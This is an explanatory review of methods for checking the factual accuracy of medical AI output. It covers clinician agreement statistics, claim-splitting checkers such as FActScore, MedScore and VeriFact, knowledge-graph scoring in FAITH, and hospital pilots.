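Here pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement. If the two raters approve shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, then pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). In the example this is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Researchers often call kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, the statisticians who proposed these labels acknowledged they were arbitrary.

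Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If two raters each reject 50 of the 1,000 claims and have 25 rejections in common, they agree on 95% of the claims and kappa is 0.47. If they each reject 500 and have 475 in common, they still agree on 95%, but kappa is 0.90. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) therefore warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms.

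Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive than kappa to rare verdicts. It uses the same formula but sets pₑ to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of p₁ and p₂. The two statistics can differ a lot on the same data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. AC1 also has a weakness when errors are rare, as the example of two people checking the 1,000 claims shows.

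| Checker | Agreement | False claims found | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 95% | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Rejects 25 false and 25 true claims | 95% | 25 of 50 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

AC1 is slightly higher for the checker that finds no false claims. A study should therefore also report how many of the false claims a checker found.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between raters. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) distinguishes a version for consistency from one for absolute agreement. If one clinician rates three answers 5, 4 and 3 and another rates them 4, 3 and 2, the consistency version is 1 because the gaps between answers are identical, but the absolute version is 0.67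 because the second clinician rates every answer one point lower.

### How unreliable ratings limit a correlation

If clinicians' ratings contain random error, even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with them. *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits the formula to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

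*Clarifying the reliability paradox* measures reliability with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. BLEU always gives the same text the same score, so its reliability can be taken as 1. If the clinicians' ratings have a reliability of 0.64, a metric whose true correlation with them is 1 would have an observed correlation of √0.64, or 0.8.

Disagreement between clinicians limits how well a metric can correlate with their ratings, but not by enough to explain the poor results of similarity metrics. Zhao and colleagues' specialists had an intraclass correlation of 0.85, which limits a metric's correlation with their ratings to about 0.92. Correcting for this raises BERTScore's correlation only from 0.41 to about 0.44. In the MedHELM test, where clinicians' intraclass correlation was 0.43, the limit would be 0.66 for one clinician's ratings. Averaging the ratings of three such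 clinicians would raise the reliability to 0.69 and the limit to 0.83.

The formula assumes that rating errors are random and unrelated to the metric's errors. If clinicians and a metric both score long answers too highly, their correlation can exceed the formula's limit. Mistakes that all the clinicians share don't lower reliability.

### Three verdicts on each of 13,290 statements

Chung and colleagues built the VeriFact-BHC dataset to test VeriFact, their system for checking text against a patient's record. For each of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, they used two accounts of the hospital stay, one from the physician's discharge summary and one that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the notes. They split these accounts into 4,182 sentences and, separately, into 9,108 shorter claims, for a total of 13,290 statements.

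Twenty-five clinicians, who all co-wrote the study, annotated the statements. Each covered 12 patients, and every statement got three verdicts. The clinicians could search a PDF of the patient's notes, which did not include the discharge summary. They labelled each statement "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "not addressed" (not mentioned). They did not see the full account a statement came from or know whether a model had written it. The work took 1,618 hours.

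If at least two of the three clinicians chose the same label, it became final. For 478 statements, all three chose different labels. Two more clinicians then reviewed these statements and, if they disagreed, settled the label with a third reviewer.

The table shows percent agreement, with AC1 in brackets.

| Statements | All | At least one "not supported" | At least one "not addressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
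| Claims from the model's text | 88.5% (0.88) | 34.0% (0.09) | 31.1% (0.03) |
| Sentences from the model's text | 84.7% (0.83) | 31.4% (0.06) | 30.8% (0.02) |
| Claims from physicians' text | 73.3% (0.64) | 33.2% (0.02) | 45.7% (0.25) |
| Sentences from physicians' text | 66.6% (0.52) | 32.1% (0.00) | 50.7% (0.34) |

Clinicians agreed less on sentences than on claims, probably because a sentence can contain both a supported fact and an unsupported one but gets only one label. Also, about a fifth of the physicians' sentences were fragments, instructions or other text without a clear statement.

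Much of the drop from 88.5% to 34.0% comes from how the cases were selected. Percent agreement here is the share of pairs of clinicians who agree, so a two-to-one split counts as 33%. Selecting statements with at least one "not supported" verdict removes every statement that all three clinicians called "supported" and keeps every split between those two labels. Suppose all the statements are supported and each clinician wrongly chooses "not supported" 2% of the time. Overall agreement would be 96%, but agreement on the selected statements would be 33%.

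The low figure is still informative because the selection includes every statement that all three clinicians called "not supported". If these made up half of the selected statements and the rest were two-to-one splits, agreement would be 67%. Across the whole dataset, 3,402 statements got at least one "not supported" verdict, including all 478 that got three different labels. Given agreement of 31% to 34%, all three clinicians must have chosen "not supported" for only about 4% to 8% of the 3,402.

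It is unclear from the figures whether an outvoted clinician had found a real error or misread the notes. Either way, the clinicians' verdicts are least reliable for the statements that a checker most needs to catch.

Pairwise agreement between clinicians also isn't directly comparable with a checker's agreement with the majority label. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. Pairwise agreement of 88.5% therefore means the average clinician matched the majority label about 94% of the time. The 94% figure slightly favours the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority.

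An LLM judge can look much better when it has to agree with only one expert instead of most of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

### Whole answers and single statements

Agreement on whole answers varies widely. Zhou and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64, with at least two clinicians grading each answer. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged 50 answers against the same safety criterion and had a kappa of 0.47. One of these clinicians had a kappa of 0.88 with the study's author on the same answers, so agreement can depend a lot on who the raters are.

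Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, avoid using whole-answer ratings to test their claim checker because agreement in their pilot was low. Graduate students with biomedical or health training rated answers to 100 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.32 for correctness and 0.27 for completeness. Ji and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of rating an open-ended answer as a whole.

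They also examined 34 cases in which the correctness ratings differed by at least two points, and most of these differences were about what "correct" should mean. In 18, the raters disagreed about whether a partial answer to a multi-part question was correct. Seven were about how far to tolerate small inaccuracies, such as in a dose range, and the other nine involved terminology and rare conditions.

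The raters agreed more closely on the quality of the claims the system had extracted, with a kappa of 0.67. They were judging how well the list of claims represented the answer, so this result does not prove that people agree more closely on whether individual claims are true.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. Six physicians evaluated 300 answers to real patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by rating up to six sentences from each. The table gives Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible verdicts.

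| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Judging answers sentence by sentence seems to help raters agree on correctness but not on relevance, which depends on the rest of the answer. Compared with judging whole answers, it also raised the correctness scores, from 0.78 to 0.99 for physicians' answers and from 0.92 to 0.98 for GPT-4's. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters judging whole answers had marked the physicians' answers down for being short.

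Physicians may have agreed so often on sentences partly because there were few errors. Bologna and colleagues also combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, counting an answer as incorrect if any rated sentence was. Kappa was 0.88, which means 94% of the pairs of verdicts agreed. The average correctness score was about 0.97. Two physicians who each approved 97% of answers at random would also agree about 94% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that physicians recognise the same errors.

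*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found much weaker agreement on single statements. Two annotators labelled each of 972 statements for factuality, and Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.51. Alpha was 0.76 when annotators judged whether a given passage supported a statement, probably because they relied less on their own background knowledge.

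### Agreement with clinicians is not truth

Clinicians could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that medical AI research relies too much on clinicians' opinions and too little on what happened to patients after treatment. Their main example is HealthBench, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 grades health conversations using criteria from physicians. Its developers report that GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other.

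Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both clinicians: no errors | Clinicians disagree | Both clinicians: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Errors | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The two clinicians and GPT-4.1 all agreed in 3,380 cases (66.2%). If they were right in all of these and GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the others, GPT-4.1 would be 66.2% accurate and the clinicians 87.7%. If GPT-4.1 was right every time, the clinicians would be 78.5% accurate. Both scenarios are extreme and unlikely, but they fit the same agreement figures, so agreement alone can't show which grader is more accurate. The table also shows that GPT-4.1 approved 246 of the 451 answers in which both clinicians found errors, which is a more practical concern.

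Kaul and Khurshid also suspect that clinicians grade according to guidelines. In HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, they traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In studies of real practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. This gap is weak evidence that the benchmark misses good clinical judgment because, as Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge, some departures from guidelines are mistakes.

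Official documents can also mislead a checker. In a published case, the drug ivacaftor resolved a woman's recurring pancreatitis, a use its US label does not cover. When Kaul and Khurshid gave Gemini the label as evidence, it accepted "ineffective" as the correct description of the drug for this patient. With the case report attached, it chose "effective, with low certainty". The case report adds evidence missing from the label, though one patient's recovery is limited evidence.

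They propose testing models more on the results of randomised trials, for example by having them predict the outcomes of completed trials. Where no trial exists, they would use patient records kept out of the model's training data. Such tests are rare. Of 789 published evaluations nominally about treatment, 702 relied on guidelines or human opinion.

The main difficulty with this proposal is that outcomes can settle only some claims. A trial can test whether most patients with uncomplicated diverticulitis recover without surgery, but not whether a note records a tumour in the left or right lung. The verdicts in VeriFact-BHC all concern what the notes contain, so someone has to read the notes. Trials also report average effects, often in carefully selected patients. Kaul and Khurshid recognise these limits of trials and propose a gradual shift towards outcome data, with people still judging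 qualities such as empathy.

Clinicians' verdicts might be more consistent if questions were clearer and included more context. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was unclear or lacked important information, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was ambiguous and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Clinicians could also agree and still be wrong if they all relied on the same outdated guideline. For claims about treatment, outcome data could reveal the mistake.

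## Checking claims against the patient's record

A patient's record can settle many questions that outcome data cannot, such as which lung has the tumour. Most reference-free checkers that use the record split the text into claims, look for evidence on each one, give each a verdict, and report the share of claims that the evidence supports.

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, made this procedure popular. They applied it to biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the evidence. For a text with n claims,

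FActScore = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is 1 if the evidence supports claim i and 0 if it does not. A model's score is the average over its texts.

The same formula works with a patient's record in place of Wikipedia. Suppose a model writes: "A 71-year-old man with asthma came to hospital with a fever and a cough. An X-ray showed pneumonia in his right lung. He has no drug allergies. He took doxycycline and went home after four days." This contains ten claims: his sex, his age, the asthma, the fever, the cough, the pneumonia, the side, the lack of allergies, the antibiotic and the length of stay. The record supports nine but lists a severe penicillin allergy, so the score is 9/10.

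### What the supported share leaves out

Small changes to this summary show how little the score depends on what matters to the patient.

| Version of the summary | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly reports no drug allergies | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |
| Reports the allergy but gets the length of stay wrong | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |
| Does not mention allergies | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| Wrongly reports no allergies and adds ten trivial truths | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |

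The false allergy claim could lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin, yet a simple count of errors gives it the same weight as a wrong length of stay. One remedy is to grade errors by severity as well as count them. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) combines a classification of errors with an assessment of clinical safety.

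A summary that leaves out the allergy gets a perfect score, because the formula only covers claims in the text. Min and colleagues' software partly compensates by multiplying the score of any text with fewer than ten claims by e^(1 − 10/n), which has the same form as BLEU's brevity penalty. With nine claims, the score falls from 1.00 to 0.89. It would fall just as far if the summary had left out the cough instead, and the penalty has no effect on a summary with thirty claims. *OmitEHR* (2026) treats detecting omissions as a separate task.

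The trivial truths in the last row could be claims such as "the patient had an X-ray" and "the patient stayed in hospital". They make the error a smaller share of the summary's claims without making the summary any safer.

A model can also get a high score by copying its source. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) examined an earlier generation of source-based metrics. Annotators compared model-written summaries for patients with HIV against the source notes and marked details that were incorrect, missing or not in the notes. Metrics that had not been exposed to clinical text correlated well with these annotations, but they relied too much on how closely a summary copied its source. Such metrics would favour a copied sentence over an accurate synthesis of several notes.

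Claim checkers that use language models are better at recognising a paraphrase, but copying from the record is still a safe way to get a high score. If a model copies "the patient needs oxygen" from a note written on the first day, the record supports the claim even if the patient was breathing normally by the third day.

A note can also contain the words of a claim without supporting it. *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes, uses ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore only to check that the quoted evidence comes from the note. It then checks separately whether the note affirms that the patient currently has the symptom. For a claim of rectal bleeding, the quote "denies rectal bleeding" would pass the first check but should fail the second.

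### How splitting fails in medical answers

A checker has to extract a claim correctly before judging it. This is fairly easy in a biography, where many sentences resemble "Michael Collins was a pilot". It is harder in medical answers, which are full of conditions and advice. If the checker drops the condition from "if you take warfarin, avoid ibuprofen", it ends up judging advice that is wrong for most people instead of a correct warning for patients on warfarin.

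*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into seven types. The examples come from the paper, except the last, which describes a result.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Unverifiable | "I spoke to your doctor" |
| Hallucinated | "The tests are rare", from a sentence beginning "If the tests are rare" |
| Incomplete | "They may recommend that you see a specialist", without the condition |
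| Incorrectly structured | "Take ibuprofen for your pain", an instruction |
| Context-dependent | "Ice is good for this situation" |
| Redundant | "Quick weight loss is not healthy" beside "Quick weight loss is never healthy" |
| Omitted | No claims at all from an answer that contains medical advice |

They wrote a splitting prompt, also called MedScore, that warns the model about these failures and supplies the text around each sentence. They compared it with the splitting methods of FActScore and VeriScore, a later system designed to extract only verifiable claims. The test used 300 doctors' answers from Reddit's r/AskDocs forum, which a language model had expanded with explanations and sympathetic remarks. Two annotators also checked every claim extracted from three of the answers.

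| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims | Valid claims in three answers | Score against the doctor's original answer | Score with GPT-4o judging from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 14 of 75 | 80.9% | 32.0% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 28 of 39 | 93.4% | 70.5% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 9 of 10 | 94.4% | 81.9% |

The answers are the same in every row, except that VeriScore's averages leave out the 44 answers from which it extracted no claims. With GPT-4o as the judge, the same answers look mostly false when FActScore splits them into claims and mostly true when VeriScore does. Two factuality scores are therefore comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims.

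From the three answers, MedScore extracted twice as many valid claims as FActScore and three times as many as VeriScore. The sample is small, though, and Huang and colleagues developed their prompt on this dataset. They also tested it on answers that ordinary users had posted on Yahoo, where the share of answers that yielded no claims was 0% for FActScore, 10% for MedScore and 54% for VeriScore.

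One Yahoo answer mentions starvation and laxatives as quick ways to lose weight, then advises against them. FActScore extracted nine claims, including "There is a recommendation being discussed". VeriScore extracted none. MedScore extracted three sensible claims, including that the answer mentions laxatives as a method for weight loss, but none contains the advice against using them, so a judge could approve all three without seeing the most important part of the answer.

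### How differently models split clinical notes

Clinical notes have other difficulties, such as shorthand, lists and sentence fragments. In *FACTEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four models split 2,168 notes from three hospital systems into facts. They scored the results with two formulas from DocLens. Fact precision is the share of extracted facts that the note entails, and fact recall is the share of the note's sentences that the extracted facts entail.

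| Model | Facts per sentence, discharge summaries | Fact precision, procedure notes | Fact recall, procedure notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 98.5% | 78.7% |
| o1-mini | 1.55 | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.98 | 95.9% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 | 84.2% | 49.4% |

For discharge summaries, o1-mini extracted 2.6 times as many facts as Llama 3 8B. The better models rarely invented facts but often left some out. Some of the missing sentences were only units, numbers or formatting errors. GPT-4o's recall rises to 92.4% when these are ignored and sentences with several facts are given more weight.

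GPT-4o made these entailment judgements, including those on facts it had generated itself. On 1,036 pairs that clinical experts had also labelled, the experts agreed with 86% of its "entailed" labels, so the table may somewhat overstate entailment. Experts also reviewed 20 decompositions in detail and found only one that contained everything in the note. Some decompositions of long notes had more than 200 facts and still left out information.

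If the splitter skips a false statement in a summary, no later step can catch it. Some checkers also split the patient's record, and a fact lost there can make a true claim look unsupported. These models are now old, and newer ones may well split notes more completely, but the result is still a reason to test the splitter separately rather than assume its claims cover the whole text.

### How VeriFact works

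VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues tested against their clinicians' verdicts, splits both the text and the record. In one of their examples, a model summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. According to the summary, doctors intubated him (put a breathing tube into his windpipe) because of worsening septic shock.

VeriFact cuts the summary into passages of at most about 100 words. Llama 3.1 70B then rewrites each passage as atomic claims, simple sentences that each express a single relation. In an alternative version, a program divides the passages into sentences instead. VeriFact processes the patient's other notes the same way and stores the resulting facts in a database with each note's type, date and time.

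VeriFact then searches the database for facts relevant to each claim. One search compares vectors that represent the meaning of whole statements, so it can match "breathing tube" with "intubated". Another gives more weight to shared words, which helps with drug names and abbreviations. VeriFact combines the results and removes exact duplicates, which are common because clinicians copy and paste text between notes.

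VeriFact then reranks the facts it has retrieved. The first search is fast but crude because it computes the vectors for the claim and the facts separately. A reranking model processes the claim together with each candidate fact and gives the pair a new relevance score. VeriFact keeps the highest-scoring facts, up to 50 in the tests.

Llama 3.1 70B then judges the claim against the retrieved facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and writes a reason. For the intubation claim, the search returned nursing notes recording that staff had intubated the man for a procedure and removed the tube soon afterwards, and the model labelled the claim "not supported". VeriFact labelled 27 of the summary's 30 claims supported, two not supported and one not addressed.

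Splitting caused problems here too. Another summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. Llama paired the items wrongly and produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, although that scan does not examine the eye.

### Why the amount of evidence matters

The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's results more than any other setting. The table shows how often VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final labels on model-written text when it used reranking and searched the patient's entire record.

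| Facts retrieved per claim | Atomic claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| 10 | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 85.3% | 91.2% |
| 50 | 88.8% | 92.7% |

If the evidence for a true claim is not among the first five facts, the judge has no good reason to accept it. Limiting the search to the current hospital stay also reduced agreement on atomic claims, from 88.8% to 83.6%. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most that Chung and colleagues' hardware could handle.

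The higher figures for sentences may also partly reflect this. A sentence contained about 2.2 atomic claims on average, so 50 sentences from the record give the judge much more information than 50 atomic facts.

The order of the same evidence can change a verdict. One claim was that a patient's confusion came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The search found a nurse's note that he had made this switch and notes in which doctors attributed the confusion to an infection. The verdict was "not supported" when the seven facts were sorted by relevance, but "supported" when they were sorted by date. The judge's only reason for the second verdict was that he had taken the Ambien, which does not establish that it caused the confusion. On average, though, the order made little difference to agreement.

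### VeriFact compared with clinicians

The abstract of the VeriFact preprint compares the system's best result, 92.7%, with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%, and suggests that VeriFact checks text against a record better than the average clinician. But the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims. For sentences, the figures are 92.7% for VeriFact and 84.7% for clinicians. For atomic claims, they are 88.8% and 88.5%.

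These pairs are still not directly comparable, because VeriFact is scored against a consensus while clinicians are scored against each other, and a consensus is usually easier to match than another individual. A clinician's agreement with the majority is roughly halfway between the pairwise figure and 100%. The middle column below uses this estimate, reduced slightly for physicians' text because all three clinicians disagreed on some statements.

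| Statements | Two clinicians with each other | Average clinician with the majority (estimate) | VeriFact with the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text, atomic claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Model's text, sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Physicians' text, atomic claims | 73.3% | 86% | 64.9% |
| Physicians' text, sentences | 66.6% | 82% | 66.8% |

VeriFact matches the average clinician on sentences from the model's text and does worse on everything else. Chung and colleagues report results for the best of 72 combinations of settings, which they chose using the same labels they used to score it. Several other combinations did almost as well, so this choice probably inflates the reported figures only slightly.

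The final study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (HLTH, 2026) gives the study's best agreement as 93.2% and again compares this with 88.5% for clinicians. The accompanying dataset, described in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), adds verdicts from several newer judge models and has 13,070 statements, slightly fewer than in the preprint.

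All these figures cover only the statements that VeriFact's own splitter produced. If the splitter dropped a false claim from a summary, neither the clinicians nor the judge saw it, so the omission did not lower agreement.

### Does VeriFact find the unsupported claims?

When Chung and colleagues merge "not supported" and "not addressed" into one negative label, VeriFact agrees with the final labels on 89.3% of the atomic claims in the model's text (AC1 = 0.88). Most of those claims are correct, so this high agreement is weak evidence that VeriFact can find the wrong ones.

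Putting these two numbers into the AC1 formula gives a chance agreement of at most about 0.14. This means that at least 92% of all verdicts were "supported", counting VeriFact's and the clinicians' final labels equally. For every 1,000 claims, VeriFact and the clinicians therefore gave at most about 156 negative verdicts in total. They disagreed on 107 claims, and each disagreement accounts for one negative verdict. That leaves at most about 49 negative verdicts, and since a claim that both rejected accounts for two, both rejected at most about 25 claims.

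This puts VeriFact's F1 for finding unsupported claims at about a third or lower. It must have missed many of the claims that clinicians rejected, flagged many that they accepted, or both. By the same reasoning, clinicians labelled about 90% or more of these claims as supported. A program that approved every claim would find no errors, but it would probably have agreed with the clinicians at least as often as VeriFact did.

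Part of the problem may be the labels. Clinicians often split two to one over whether a claim was unsupported, so a checker that disagrees with the majority is not always wrong. Still, anyone choosing a checker to catch errors should look first at the results for unsupported claims.

Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact also tends to label claims "not supported" when clinicians label them "not addressed". In the example of the man with the infected bile duct, it labelled a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) "not supported" because the retrieved facts did not mention it. Under the study's definitions, the label should have been "not addressed". The distinction matters because a clinician would correct a contradiction but might keep a new detail that the patient had just reported.

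### Text written by physicians

VeriFact did much worse on physicians' summaries, which contain many statements that the available notes do not support. Clinicians tended to label these "not addressed", but VeriFact often labelled them "not supported". Merging the two labels raised its best agreement with the clinicians from 64.9% to 79.2% for atomic claims and from 66.8% to 78.5% for sentences.

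This matters even if hospitals plan to check only model-written text, because clinicians edit the drafts. A doctor may add something the patient said that morning or a decision made on a phone call. Chung and colleagues expect that such edits could lower agreement on atomic claims from 88.8% towards 79.2%. The checker could then be most likely to flag the details that only the doctor knew.

### Errors in the record

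VeriFact treats everything in the record as true. If the record of a patient with type 2 diabetes wrongly lists type 1, VeriFact should label a summary's claim of type 1 "supported" and a claim of type 2 "not supported". Improving how it splits text into claims, searches the record or judges each claim would only make it give these wrong verdicts more consistently. VeriFact checks whether a summary is faithful to the record, which is a good check on factuality only to the extent that the record is accurate.

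Correcting the mistake may not help, because the old note stays in the record and the search can still find it. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but several copied notes that repeat the wrong diagnosis in slightly different words can still outnumber a single correction. Some versions give the judge the dates, so it could weight the latest note more heavily, but a recent note may itself contain text copied from an old one. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) also names noise in the record as a difficulty for this approach.

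An incomplete record causes the opposite error. If a patient is new to a hospital and nobody has imported the earlier notes, the check will label most of a correct medical history "not addressed".

Model-written notes can also introduce errors into the record itself. If a doctor signs a draft that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", the error becomes part of the record and can support the same claim in the next summary. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studies how longer notes and overstated diagnoses from one model affect other models that read them later. Its checker compares claims with the treating clinician's summary and counts a claim as contradicted if it states as fact a finding that the clinician raised only as a possibility. This rule can catch the pneumonia error only if the evidence still contains the original wording.

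### Use in hospitals

Two US hospital systems have tried versions of VeriFact on their own records. In September 2025, Stanford Medicine gave about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians access to ChatEHR, which lets them ask a language model questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 23,000 sessions in the first three months. The most common request was for a summary.

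Shah and colleagues adapted VeriFact's method to monitor these summaries, using a 10% sample of sessions from September to December 2025. They estimate an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. A hallucination here is a statement with no support in the retrieved part of the record, such as a procedure that nobody documented. An inaccuracy contradicts the record, for example by giving a laboratory value of 5.0 instead of 3.5. The check ran on stored logs of routine use, so it measured errors after clinicians had already seen the summaries.

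A study at Duke Health gives reason for caution about such estimates. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used a modified VeriFact to check the output of Scout, another tool for searching patient records. GPT-4.1 judged the claims in Scout's output for 70 tasks based on real patients' charts and found few errors. The team then checked every claim for five of the patients by hand and found that the chart supported most of the claims GPT-4.1 had flagged as errors.

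False alarms can outnumber real errors when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of them but also flags 8% of the correct ones. It will flag 40 real errors and 76 correct claims, so about two thirds of its warnings will be false. Stanford's estimates could be too high for this reason, or too low if the checker missed many real errors.

Another Stanford project, MedAgentBrief, checked its text before doctors saw it. The system, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted and refined discharge summaries, checked them for hallucinations, then linked each statement to its source note. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the system emailed its drafts overnight to 11 attending physicians during a ten-week pilot on a general medicine unit. The physicians could use, edit or ignore each draft.

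Their feedback was mostly favourable. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that hallucinations were rare and that physicians generally rated the risk of harm as low. This doesn't show how many hallucinations the checking step removed, since the first drafts may have contained few. Physicians also reported some omissions, which a check of only the draft's statements cannot find.

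## Checking claims against medical literature and knowledge graphs

When a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, most of the answer is general medical knowledge that a hospital record can't confirm or refute. A checker can search research papers, guidelines and health websites for evidence, but it must find the right passage and interpret it correctly. A knowledge graph contains medical knowledge that people or software have already turned into links between concepts. Looking up a link is simpler than interpreting a paper, but many medical facts can't be expressed as a single link.

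### How FAITH finds evidence

FAITH, the system that Zhou and colleagues compared with British clinicians' ratings, uses a knowledge graph. GPT-4o lists the medical terms in an answer and then the relations between them, using a prompt that includes five examples from clinicians. It then looks for missed claims in further rounds of prompting, and must also recheck its own list sceptically. The result is a list of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object.

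FAITH then matches each subject and object to a concept in the UMLS, the collection of medical vocabularies that MEDCON also uses. The spellings "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) therefore match the same concept in the graph.

Next, FAITH searches for the shortest path between the two concepts. A path can be a single link or pass through other concepts. For the claim that smoking causes haemoptysis, the path might run from smoking to lung cancer ("causes") and then to haemoptysis ("has symptom"). Examining every path would take too long in such a large graph, and Zhou and colleagues regard the shortest as the most informative.

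### How FAITH scores a path

Suppose the path p has k concepts, e₁ to eₖ, joined by k − 1 relations, r₁ to rₖ₋₁. FAITH compares each of these relations with r̂, the relation in the claim t, by taking the cosine between their text vectors. The average is the similarity S:

S(p, t) = [cos(r₁, r̂) + … + cos(rₖ₋₁, r̂)] / (k − 1)

It then divides S by a quantity D, which grows as the path gets longer or less informative:

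W(p, t) = S(p, t) / D

D = Σ [e^(α·PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r̂)] + 1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r̂), with the sum running from i = 2 to k − 1

The remaining symbols are:

- u(rᵢ, r̂), the co-occurrence of two relations, which is higher when the graph ties them more closely together
- PR(eᵢ), the PageRank of a concept in the middle of the path, which is higher for concepts with many important connections
- α, a scaling constant, set to 100

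(The e with an exponent is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718.)

A direct link has no middle concepts, so the sum is empty. If the similarity is 0.9 and the co-occurrence is 0.8, D is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the score is 0.9/1.25 = 0.72.

For a two-step path, suppose the similarity is 0.6, both co-occurrences are 0.5, and the middle concept has a PageRank of 0.001. The first term of D is e^0.1/0.5, about 2.21, and the second is 1/0.5 = 2, so the score is 0.6/4.21, about 0.14. If the middle concept were very general, with a PageRank of 0.01, the score would fall to about 0.08. This penalty makes sense because a concept like "disease" connects almost all other concepts to each other.

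The score for a whole answer is the average over its claims and can range from -1 to 1. Zhou and colleagues interpret positive values as agreement with medical knowledge and negative ones as contradiction. But both example claims could be true, even though one scores five times as high as the other. A low score may therefore mean only that the graph records a fact indirectly. An answer's average also depends on how many of its claims have direct links.

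### Telling "indicated" from "contraindicated"

A direct link between a drug and a disease can mean either that the drug treats the disease or that patients with the disease must not take it. Zhou and colleagues added the similarity S to tell such cases apart. Since D is always positive, the score can be negative only if S is negative.

But text vectors separate opposites poorly, as BERTScore's trouble with "started" and "stopped" showed. If the cosine between "indicated" and "contraindicated" were 0.7 and the co-occurrence 0.8, a claim that a drug is indicated would score 0.56 against a link recording that it is contraindicated, four times the score of the indirect claim above. A short list of opposite relations would probably handle such pairs more reliably than a cosine.

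### How strong the evidence for FAITH is

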